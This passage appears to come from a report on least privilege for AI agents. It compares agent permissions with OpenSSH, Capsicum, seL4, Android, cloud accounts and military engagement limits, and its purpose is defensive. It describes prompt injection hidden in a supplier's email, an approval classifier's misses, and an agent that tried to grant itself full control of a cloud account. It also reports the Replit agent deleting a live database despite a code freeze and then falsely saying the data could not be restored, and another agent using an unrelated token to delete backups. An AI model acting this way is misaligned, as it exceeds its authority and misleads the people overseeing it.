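- It must have been visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't slip it under a finger that is already moving.
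- Only input from a real keyboard, mouse, touchscreen or microphone counts, so the app can't press it.

The system doesn't have to stop apps from drawing fake buttons, because pressing a fake one grants nothing. Roesner and colleagues built a prototype and ran two user studies, with 139 and 186 people. They concluded that their system matched people's expectations better than the permission systems of the time, under which many apps asked for more permissions than they needed.

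### Clicking on invoice 417

For the invoice agent, the bookkeeping software could show the director a list of unpaid invoices, with the supplier and the amount from the company's own records. The director clicks on the ones the agent should handle. Each click runs something like this, using the `make_payment` function that created the earlier payment capability:

```python
def director_clicks(number):
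    invoice = ledger.find(number)
    pay = make_payment(bank, invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
    agent_capabilities[f"pay_{number}"] = pay
```

When the director clicks on invoice 417, she tells the agent which invoice to pay and gives it the right to pay it, so she doesn't have to approve its use of the bank separately. If she doesn't click on invoice 418 because the goods were damaged, the agent has no `pay_418` capability, and a hidden instruction in the supplier's email can't give it one.

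The protections that Roesner and colleagues describe apply here too. The list has to come from the bookkeeping software, because an agent that could write the list could put a false amount beside a familiar name. An agent that operates the director's browser could click on the invoices itself, so the software would have to ignore the agent's clicks, for instance by showing the list on a separate device.

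The director's click records her choice, but she may still have chosen badly. A false report from the agent could still mislead her, so the list should show the warehouse's record beside each invoice and keep the agent's account somewhere else. A "select all" button would also bring back much of the problem with approval requests, since pressing it takes no more thought than approving one.

### When nobody is there to choose

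This approach works as long as a person is using the computer, but people often hand a task to an agent so that they can do something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who must approve every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. A grant that depends on a click has the same problem. If the invoice agent finds at two in the morning that it needs a credit note, the director isn't there to pick the file.

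She could choose everything in advance, but she would again have to guess what the task will need. A sandbox has the same drawback. The agent can work freely inside it without asking, but somebody has to configure each new thing it needs, and giving it access to the network or the host computer weakens the isolation.

Anthropic uses another model to approve an agent's actions. In auto mode, which became the default for most new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, a classifier checks each action that could do real harm. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without this check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from using them to persuade the classifier, which is consistent with what *OverAct*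 showed about justifications. Because the classifier doesn't receive the tools' output, it also isn't exposed to text an attacker has planted there.

The classifier refused 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. In a separate test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be from about 9% to 30%.

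In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Unlike a capability, which specifies what it permits, a classifier has to infer permission from a conversation, which can be too ambiguous to settle what the user agreed to.

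Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, tested prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the checks switched off, so the resistance came mostly from the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of the effect of automatic review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

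When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended and can't ask, the program stops. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A classifier of this kind can refuse an action, but it doesn't narrow the agent's underlying permissions. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The classifier caught the attempt, but the description of the incident includes no other limit that would have stopped it. If the agent's own credentials hadn't allowed it to assign that role, the attempt would have failed whatever the classifier decided.

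### Temporary elevation with a record

A company can also give the agent a specific permission for a short time and have someone check afterwards how it was used. System administrators have long used a similar approach on Unix, where the `sudo` command runs a program with an administrator's rights and can log who used it. In its usual form, though, `sudo` gives the user all of an administrator's authority, and an agent needs something narrower. Many hospitals let a doctor open the record of another doctor's patient in an emergency, then ask the doctor to explain.

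Suppose the company allows the invoice agent to borrow read access to one supplier's credit notes when an invoice refers to them. The enforcement point makes the grant and writes the record:

```text
02:14  invoice agent, task: pay invoice 417
       requested  read "credit notes / supplier 88"
       reason     invoice 417 cites credit note 52
       granted    10 minutes, under rule 6
02:15  opened     credit-note-52.pdf
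02:24  expired
```

The credit note is for €200, so the agent uses `pay_417` to pay €1,050 instead of €1,250. In the morning, the director can see which file the agent opened and the reason it gave. The enforcement point must write this record, because a manipulated agent could leave out the file that matters. The enforcement point should also check the stated reason against the invoice where it can, because the model can always supply a reason.

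Later review can't undo everything. If the agent had borrowed the right to pay any supplier, the money would be gone by morning. Borrowing therefore suits actions whose effects the company can reverse or delay, such as preparing a payment that waits for the director's approval. Reading can't be reversed either, so the limits on where the agent can send information have to stay in place after the borrowed authority ends, as they do in elastic least privilege.

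Like the person who approves requests, the reviewer can tire. If the agent borrows access two hundred times a night, the director will skim the list or stop opening it. A long list usually means the agent's original permissions were too narrow. If nearly every invoice from supplier 88 cites a credit note, the company should add the credit-note folder to the agent's normal permissions. The director then has fewer entries to read, and those that remain are more unusual.

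## What happened when narrow permissions were tried at scale

A company can give its agent access to the credit-note folder in a minute. If supplier 88 later stops issuing credit notes, somebody should remove that access, but nothing breaks if they forget. Programmers and administrators have faced similar choices about permissions for decades, on login servers, phones and cloud accounts. Narrow permissions have worked well where a few specialists built them into software that everybody else used, but much less well where thousands of developers or customers each had to choose their own.

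### A login server in two parts

OpenSSH is widely used software for logging in to computers over a network. Its server has to read data from strangers before verifying their identity. It also needs superuser authority, which allows it to do almost anything on a Unix machine, because it checks passwords and starts programs under other people's accounts. In early versions one process did both jobs, so a bug in the code that read network packets could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

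Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, explain how they divided the work. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a second process, the child. Before reading anything from the network, the child switches to an unused account and moves into an empty directory that it can't leave. It then handles the conversation with the visitor, but it has to ask the monitor for anything that needs privilege:

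1. To set up encryption, the child asks the monitor to sign a summary of the exchange with the server's private key. It gets the signature and never sees the key.
2. The child asks whether the visitor's user name may log in.
3. The child passes on the password, and the monitor checks it.
4. If the password is right, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new child with that user's authority and no more.

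The monitor accepts each request only at its own stage, and shuts down if it gets one that isn't allowed. An attacker who takes over the child can therefore request very little. The attacker can't get further by claiming that the login succeeded, because the monitor determines that itself. A general-purpose sandbox around the whole server can't detect whether anyone has logged in, so it would have to permit everything that a logged-in user might do.

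Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws in OpenSSH. Three, in the packet-handling code, the zlib compression library and one of the login methods, could have let a stranger become the superuser without a password. The other two could have let an ordinary user do so. By their analysis, the divided server contains the damage from all five, including some flaws that were discovered only after they had built it. The zlib flaw is the most persuasive case, because no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found a bug in another project's library.

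The programmers altered only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and wrote some 3,000 new ones. The change made logging in at most seven milliseconds slower. About two thirds of the code, counting libraries, now runs without privilege. If bugs are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of future bugs should give an attacker no extra authority.

Two flaws from 2024 show why it matters whether a flaw is in the privileged parent process or the child process. OpenSSH (2024) announced a critical flaw that might let an attacker run any code as the superuser. Privilege separation could not contain it because it was in the parent. While reviewing that flaw before the announcement, the security researcher Solar Designer found a related one in the child process of Red Hat's version of OpenSSH. Because the child has reduced privileges, the "immediate impact is lower", Solar Designer (2024)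 wrote on a security mailing list. Nobody had tried to exploit this second flaw at the time.

The boundary between the processes can also have faults. The original design used shared memory to pass compression state from the child to the monitor. According to release notes that the Unix company Xinuos distributes with its OpenSSH package, an error in that shared memory could have let an attacker who already controlled the child attack the monitor. The developers removed the compression feature that needed the shared memory.

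OpenSSH's developers have since strengthened the separation. The 2024 release removed the last way to turn it off, which had already required changing the code, and moved the part that waits for connections into a much smaller program. The following year's release put the login code into a separate program, so it runs in a different address space from the code that handles the rest of the connection (OpenSSH, 2025).

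### Capsicum and programs nobody designed for it

OpenSSH's developers had to build their sandbox from old Unix parts, such as empty directories and spare accounts, and the child process could still open network connections. *Capsicum*, a 2010 paper by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes a better mechanism that they added to FreeBSD, a Unix system. A program that enters "capability mode" can't leave it, and can no longer open files by name, look up other programs or make new connections to network addresses. It can use only the files and connections it already holds or that another program passes to it, each with its own list of permitted operations.

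The researchers converted several existing programs, and the effort each took depended mostly on how it was already organised. The easiest to convert was tcpdump, a network traffic display tool with a long history of security flaws. It opens its traffic source at the start and then only interprets and prints what arrives, so adding two lines of code between those stages put the risky second stage into capability mode.

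Then tcpdump stopped translating numeric addresses into names. The library responsible read its settings file only when first used, and by then the program could no longer open files. The researchers switched to a separate local service for the lookups. They also noticed that tcpdump could still read the user's key presses through the terminal, and fixed that with a few more lines of code.

Sandboxing the compression program gzip took 409 new lines of code, an increase of about 16%, because the program had never been divided into parts. The new version at first seemed to run faster than the old one, because the user's chosen compression level wasn't passed to the sandboxed half, which used the wrong compression method.

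Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, has 4.3 million lines of code, and sandboxing it took only about 100 more. Its developers had already done the hard part by splitting it into processes that exchange messages. On Windows, by contrast, Chromium's sandbox took more than 22,000 lines, and code inside it could still contact any server on the internet or read certain USB sticks.

SELinux, a security system for Linux, was the other option that needed little code, at 200 lines. It can express very exact rules, but Watson and colleagues report that people grant broad rights in practice because exact rules are hard to write and maintain. The rules are also stored separately from the program, so an administrator has to install new ones whenever the program's needs change.

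### What seL4's proofs cover

Capsicum's restrictions depend on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, and OpenSSH's depend on the kernel of whatever system it runs on. A bug in the kernel could undo these restrictions. The designers of seL4, a capability-based kernel of about 10,000 lines, addressed this risk by proving their code correct.

The seL4 project lists several machine-checked proofs. The central one shows that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes. Another covers the translation from source code to machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Others show that, under the specification, a program can't change data, take resources or read information without authorisation. Not every type of processor has all of these proofs.

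The project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, in testing or in use, since the first proof in 2009. The developers keep this record themselves, but it is more believable because they also report errors in every kind of code that the proofs leave out.

The list of things seL4's proofs leave out is fairly short. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code for one processor family and 1,200 lines of startup code as unproven. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as documented and that no device writes directly to memory it shouldn't touch. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still signal a secret by varying how long something takes, which is one of Lampson's covert channels.

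A correct kernel also enforces bad grants. If whoever sets up the system gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory, the isolation guarantee doesn't apply. Heiser (2026) argues in *seL4* that seL4 isn't prone to confused-deputy attacks because it has no ambient authority. That is right about the kernel's own decisions, but a program running on it can still misuse a capability it holds, as the invoice agent did with `pay_418`.

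The first proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser estimates that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which rules out verifying an ordinary operating system with tens of millions of lines in the same way. The verified version still runs on only one processor core.

seL4 now runs in military drones and in electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO, but Heiser, who helped create it, is frank about how hard it is to use. It comes with no file system, no networking and no device drivers. Most successful projects either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university. His group's answer is LionsOS, a set of ready-made parts in which the designer fixes at the start which parts may communicate, and never has to handle a capability directly.

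### A third of Android apps

In each of these three projects, experts spent months or years on one system. Android gave the same job to every app developer. In 2011, developers had to list the permissions their app needed, such as access to the internet or the camera, and the phone enforced the list.

In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues tested whether developers requested more permissions than their apps needed. To find out which permission each Android function required, they used software to call the functions automatically and recorded which permissions the phone checked. They then built Stowaway, a tool that lists the functions an app calls, works out which permissions those calls need and compares them with the ones the app requests.

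"Android Permissions Demystified" (2011) examined 940 apps and found that about a third requested at least one permission they didn't use. More than half of those requested just one extra, which suggests that most developers were trying to request only what their apps needed. Android's documentation gave them little help, listing permission requirements for 78 functions when the researchers found more than 1,200 that had them.

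Other excess permissions came from developers' misunderstandings. Some copied code, along with its permissions, from examples online. Some requested the camera permission although their app only used the phone's own camera app to take pictures. Others left in permissions they had needed only for testing.

The study counted only permissions that an app didn't use at all. An app that needed the internet permission to fetch a weather forecast could also use it to send data to any server, and Stowaway would not have flagged it.

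### Cloud accounts

The figures for cloud computing look far worse, although they come mostly from companies that sell tools for managing permissions. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reported in 2022 on more than 680,000 users, programs and other identities at some 200 organisations. By its count, 99% of them had permissions they had not used for 60 days. Microsoft, which was also selling such a tool, reported in 2023 that identities used about 1% of the permissions they held.

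The two numbers measure different things. Unit 42 counted an identity if it had any excess permissions, even one unused out of twenty. Microsoft's figure is the share of all granted permissions that are used, and broad grants lower it quickly. Suppose a program needs three operations on a storage service and an administrator gives it a standard role that covers all 150. That one lazy choice leaves the program using 2% of its permissions.

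Some unused permissions are also necessary. A program that closes the year's accounts is idle for most of the year, and a company needs permission to restore backups even if it never has to use it. A company could therefore safely remove less than the vendors' figures suggest. Even with a generous allowance for both points, most cloud identities seem to hold much more than they need. The excess is larger than on Android, where a developer chose from perhaps a hundred permissions rather than tens of thousands.

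### Why the excess only grows

Excess permissions get in through poor documentation and copied settings. They stay because they may cause no trouble for years, and the person eventually harmed may not be the administrator who granted them. When an administrator grants too little, a program fails the same day and somebody complains, as happened when tcpdump stopped translating addresses.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default for this reason, but at scale it has a side effect they didn't discuss when recommending it. If users complain only about missing permissions, every correction adds a permission, and an administrator who responds sensibly to each complaint will end up with a system that permits nearly everything.

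The person who sets a program's permissions also rarely knows how the program works internally. The tcpdump problem surprised researchers who were reading its code, and an administrator with a deadline and a vague error message will reasonably pick the broadest role that makes the message go away.

### Agent frameworks and tool servers

Agents have inherited these habits and work faster. In 2026, Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agent programs, of which OpenClaw is the best known. The other three are related to it; one puts security first, one aims to be small, and one wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. In all four, the code that decides whether the agent may open a file runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages.

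OpenSSH was in this position before its developers divided it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the message-handling code faces no barrier between that code and the file check. All four programs also put trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same model context, so the attacker may not need a flaw in the code.

Between its release in November 2025 and May 2026, OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 registered vulnerabilities, five of them critical. The number is high partly because many people were looking for flaws, since OpenClaw had become one of the most popular projects on GitHub. Pirch and colleagues think well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but not those that come from what these agents are meant to do.

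Their users also install a lot of software written by other people. Marketplaces offer over a million "skills", which are packages of instructions that can include programs. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills.

For tool servers, the programs through which agents reach outside services, the evidence is thinner. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which change things as well as read them. The count doesn't measure how much each tool can access. They also cite Bühler and colleagues, who found that Model Context Protocol servers often have broad access to the computer they run on. With that access, a server that only needs to look up the weather can read the user's files.

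### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then said he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

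The freeze existed only as text in the agent's conversation, while the agent's database connection still allowed every change. A read-only connection would have prevented the deletion, and so would a connection to a separate development copy, with another program applying finished changes to the live system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development from live databases automatically. This protects the customers, probably most of them, who have never thought about database permissions.

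The deletion of PocketOS's database and backups in April 2026 has a less obvious remedy, because the agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Three different limits might have helped:

- If the agent could read only the files its task required, it would not have found the token.
- If the token had allowed only the job that somebody created it for, and that job wasn't deleting storage, the request would have failed.
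- If deleting backups had required a separate credential, kept out of the agent's reach, the company would have lost the database but could have restored it.

The second limit is the most dependable because it works no matter who finds the token or how. It is also the limit that the person setting up the agent is least likely to think of, since the token belonged to earlier work. A review of an agent's permissions has to include every credential the agent can read.

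Neither incident involved an attacker. A better model or a clearer instruction might have avoided both, but the narrower credentials would have worked with the models and instructions these people had.

### When the enforcement fails

All of this assumes that the limits hold. AI agents have got past their intended limits through flaws in containment, as OpenAI documented in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Even carefully written permissions do little to restrict an agent if the software that enforces them has such flaws.

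How well the invoice agent's €1,250 limit holds depends on where it is enforced. If `pay_417` runs in the same Python process as code the agent writes, that code can extract the bank connection from the function and bypass the limit. If the payment service enforces the limit, the agent's payment credential can't pay out more than €1,250 even if the agent escapes its sandbox completely. Any further damage would depend on what else the agent found outside the sandbox, which is another reason not to leave powerful tokens in files.

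Anyone who checks requests should also assume that the checker has bugs. OpenSSH's monitor is easier to defend than the rest of the server because it is small and accepts only a few kinds of requests, yet the privileged code around it still had a critical flaw after two decades of scrutiny. Agent frameworks that are a few months old are unlikely to do better.

### Practices that the record supports

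The most successful limits were on by default. Administrators who installed OpenSSH got the divided server without configuring anything. Replit's separate databases work the same way. An agent framework could likewise start every new agent without tools or access to the network or the user's files, so that a hurried user who changes nothing ends up with a narrow grant.

Somebody still has to find out which permissions the agent needs, and watching it work is usually more reliable than guessing. Watson and colleagues recommend this method for converting old programs. Capsicum returns a distinct error when a program lacks a capability, and FreeBSD's tracing tools show which file the program was trying to open, so a programmer can run the program on real work and list the capabilities it lacks. A trace covers only what the program does during that run, so the run has to include rare jobs, such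 as year-end accounts and recovery from a failure.

A trace of tcpdump shows what the program needs, but an agent's trace can also include tools it used without needing them. In the PRISM experiments, which removed tools one at a time, agents often searched logs through a powerful command line that they could do without. Copying permissions from such a trace would make the excess access permanent, so someone has to check whether the task still succeeds without each permission, or at least without each dangerous one.

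Observation can't help if the available permissions are all too broad. Only the platform's maker can fix that, by offering narrower operations. OpenSSH's monitor, for example, signs one summary and keeps the key. A bank could offer an operation that pays one registered invoice, so that each customer wouldn't have to write a correct `make_payment`. Making exact rules possible isn't enough, because SELinux gave people a language for writing them and they mostly didn't use it. Platform makers also need to provide good documentation, since a lack of it contributed to Android apps requesting permissions they didn't need.

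Finally, because complaints only add permissions, something else has to remove them. Since 2020 Android has reset the permissions of apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. The company could likewise let its agent's access to the credit-note folder lapse after 90 days in which no invoice cites a credit note. Sooner or later this will remove access the agent needs. The director will put up with that if she can restore the folder with one click, but if it takes a form and two days' wait, she will ask for the agent to have permanent access to everything and will probably get it.

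## Whether military engagement bounds follow the same principle

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege. Under this rule, an officer with clearance for secret documents may still see only the ones her duties require, so if she turns out to be a spy, she can betray only what she has read.

Armed forces also limit what their people and weapons may attack. These limits matter more now that some weapons choose their own targets without a person approving each attack. A commander who launches such a weapon, like a finance director who leaves the invoice agent running overnight, has to decide beforehand what the machine may do. But military limits come from a different tradition, so any comparison with least privilege has to rest on how those limits work.

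### Rules of engagement and weapons control status

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when and how they may use force. They might ban fire near a hospital or require a general's approval to strike a bridge. A commander can use them to forbid an attack that the law of war allows, but not to permit one that it forbids.

Air-defence crews need something quicker to apply, because they may have less than a minute to decide. In US doctrine, a commander sets one of three weapons control statuses:

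| Status | What the crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any aircraft it has not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only aircraft it has identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order |

An air-defence crew at "weapons free" may shoot down an aircraft nobody can identify, because the order lists only what is forbidden. A crew at "weapons tight" may not, because that order lists what is permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours "tight", but refusal isn't always the safe choice in air defence, since a crew that wrongly holds its fire may let a bomber through. A commander who expects many enemy aircraft and few friendly ones may have good reason to choose "free".

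The crew may fire in self-defence under all three statuses. This right resembles ambient authority, since any crew under threat has it without a commander granting it for a particular target. It contributed to a fatal accident in 2003.

### Kill boxes

In US doctrine, a kill box is a three-dimensional area in which forces may attack ground targets without coordinating each attack with the commander who set up the box. A "blue" kill box allows attacks from the air, and a "purple" one also allows artillery fire, with measures to keep aircraft out of the shells' path. Crews must still identify their targets and follow the rules of engagement.

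Suppose a pilot finds an enemy column in the desert. Outside a kill box, she may have to radio for clearance while the staff check whether friendly troops are nearby. Inside one, the staff have already checked, so she can attack at once.

A kill box therefore exists partly to speed up attacks. A capability can also save time, since `pay_417` lets the invoice agent act without asking the director each time. The two differ in what determines their size. The bookkeeping software fits `pay_417` to a single debt, and any euro above that would be a mistake. A commander sizes a kill box so that pilots can quickly attack whatever they find there, and a larger box may do this better. Because that task is open-ended, it doesn't limit the size of the box, but the risk to friendly troops and civilians does.

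### Limits inside the weapon

In a kill box, a pilot still picks each target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects targets itself. Its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some of these weapons use no artificial intelligence and only compare sensor readings with a stored description of a target.

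The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on these weapons. It requires testing, training and doctrine that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must break off the attack or get more input from an operator, much as a KeyKOS program whose meter ran out needed more time from its keeper.

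The version it replaced, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), mentioned the timeframe but not the area. However, the older wording was stricter in one respect, because it called for measures that would "ensure" this behaviour.

Neither version sets a maximum. The limits have to match the commander's intentions, so a weapon that searches a whole province for a week could comply if that is what the commander intends. The directive requires a limit but, unlike least privilege, doesn't require the smallest one that the mission needs. The law of war and the rules of engagement, which the directive also requires commanders to follow, may fill part of the gap.

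The 2012 directive also did not let semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft gain authority when they lost communications. These weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. If the radio link failed, they were not to attack any target or specific group of targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected.

Under the 2023 directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opposition take it outside what the officials approved. Progent applies the same logic to software permissions by checking whether new rules would let an agent do more than the old ones.

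The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review. They include weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. A person who had to approve each shot might be too slow to stop twenty incoming missiles.

### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has argued since 2021 for international rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people. For the rest, it has proposed limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use.

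Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the treaty's expert group to add two restrictions to a draft.

One proposed rule would ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target but still wears the same uniform, so a weapon that recognises uniforms could easily miss the surrender.

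The other would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Under the law of war, a civilian object can also become a military objective through its use. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same throughout. A warship is much less likely to become a civilian object while a weapon is on its way.

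Both proposals limit targets to those whose descriptions tend to stay true. A payment credential seldom needs this restriction, because supplier 88 will still be the same supplier however long the payment takes.

### The expert group's text

The expert group worked for three years on elements for a possible instrument. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes close to describing a credential. Under it, states would limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake by itself. In 2023 the group had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

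The draft has three further measures that bear on the comparison:

- The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Operators must be able to deactivate it in good time, "and/or" it must have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- It must operate within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

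The ban on changing mission parameters resembles the rule that the holder of a macaroon can narrow its permissions but not widen them. The "and/or" in the second measure means that a weapon that destroys itself after forty minutes would satisfy the measure, even if nobody could recall the weapon during that time. The draft uses "should" for all of these measures but firmer language for its outright prohibitions.

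The provisional draft later changed a good deal. By August 2026 the restriction to military objectives had been removed, and the ICRC was asking for it to be restored. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At that meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

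Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists some of the cuts. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or a weapon's design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The December draft is therefore evidence of the limits negotiators considered, but its wording is not what they agreed to.

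The report isn't binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia favor national guidelines over binding international rules. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control.

The treaty's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the conference left open whether the instrument should be legally binding, and that the experts may make a recommendation on this. The conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but it sets no numerical limits on the area or duration of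 an engagement.

### An engagement box written as a credential

An engagement box is a bounded area and period in which a weapon may attack specified kinds of target without further approval. Suppose a brigade sends out three armed drones, each with two missiles, to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft guns. An officer could write their box like this:

```text
issued by   brigade headquarters
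held by     drones 1, 2 and 3
target      air-defence radar vehicle
area        box K4, 4 km by 6 km
period      02:00 to 02:40
number      2 attacks in total
```

The invoice agent's payment credential has similar fields, if the payment service keeps a running total:

| | Engagement box | Payment credential |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Anything that matches a radar vehicle | Supplier 88's account |
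| Area | 24 square kilometres | One payment service |
| Period | 40 minutes | Until 17:00 on 31 October |
| Quantity | 2 attacks | €1,250 |
| Who checks the target | The drone's own sensors and software | The payment service |
| How to cancel it | Radio the drones, if they can hear | Delete the root key |
| How to undo a mistake | Impossible | Ask for the money back |

The first four rows make the comparison attractive. In both cases, somebody limits the harm before the machine starts work, without having to predict how it might go wrong. If the drones' software fails completely, they can destroy at most two things, within 24 square kilometres and 40 minutes. If the model behind the invoice agent does whatever an attacker wants, the company can lose at most €1,250 through this credential.

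Military engagement authority can also be narrowed as it passes down a chain of command. An army headquarters might allow attacks on radars anywhere in a large sector until dawn. The brigade can limit that to box K4 for 40 minutes, and the drone operator can limit it to one attack. None of them should be able to pass on more authority than they received.

Armies enforce this differently, however. They don't need cryptography to stop a brigade officer from entering a larger area into the drone, because she has been trained to obey headquarters' orders and may face a court martial if she doesn't. The December draft also relies on this. It calls for a responsible chain of human command because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A software agent has nothing comparable to lose, so its limits can't depend on the threat of punishment.

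If three drones each hold a copy of the box and can't contact each other, they may make six attacks instead of two, unless the officer divides the two attacks among them beforehand. This is the same problem as with the three sub-agents and the €10,000.

### A description in place of a name

`pay_417` refers to one supplier's account, while the box refers to anything in the area that the drone's software classifies as a radar vehicle. The officer may not know how many of these there are, if any.

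The Geneva experts had to make a similar distinction when they defined an autonomous weapon. Just before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon counts as autonomous if they give it only a category and it works out which objects belong.

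A weapon that an operator has locked onto a particular ship is closer to holding a capability, because a person has chosen the target. But the weapon has only a stored image or position to follow, so it can lose the ship and hit another, while `pay_417` contains a reference that can't change to a different account.

With a description, the risk depends on what else is in the area. Let $q$ be the chance that the software mistakes an ordinary truck for a radar vehicle, and suppose it examines $n$ trucks and errs on each independently. The chance of at least one mistake is

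$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1 in 200, this comes to about 3% for a box in empty hills with 6 trucks and about 95% for a box over a town with 600, even though the software is equally accurate in both places. Limits on area and time reduce $n$, and the limit on attacks caps how many trucks the drones can destroy even if they make many mistakes. The number of other accounts at the bank doesn't matter for the payment credential, because the agent can't choose among them.

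An agent can also hold a permission defined by a description. If the finance director let the invoice agent "pay anything that looks like an overdue bill", that permission would resemble the engagement box more than `pay_417`, and every message in the inbox would add to the risk.

### People who arrive after the check

Suppose the brigade studies images of box K4 at 01:30 and sees no civilians. The drones arrive at 02:00. At 02:25 a family fleeing a nearby village drives into the box and stops beside a radar vehicle. The drone that attacks the vehicle at 02:30 complies with every field in its box.

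A payment service avoids a similar gap by checking the remaining allowance and subtracting the payment in one uninterruptible step. A weapon can't do this, because even if it repeats its checks just before firing, conditions can change while the missile is in flight.

The time limit on a payment credential therefore stops a thief from continuing to use it, while the time limit on an engagement box stops the commander from relying on outdated knowledge of the area. Forty minutes might be short enough for an empty desert but far too long for a road that refugees are using.

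The law of war also requires judgements that are not among the box's fields. An attacker must take feasible precautions to protect civilians and must not cause them excessive harm. Two attacks on radar vehicles may meet these requirements in the hills but violate them beside a school. The officer has to make this judgement in advance for everywhere the drones might attack, or make the box small enough for one judgement to cover all of it.

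### A weapon that checks its own target

The payment service that checks the payee is separate from the model it limits. Designers could likewise enforce three of an engagement box's four fields with parts separate from the software that recognises targets, so that a fault in that software wouldn't affect them. A clock can end the mission at 02:40, a simple counter can lock the launcher after two attacks, and a position receiver can stop the drone at the edge of the box. An enemy may still be able to send false position signals, so the area limit is weaker than the other two.

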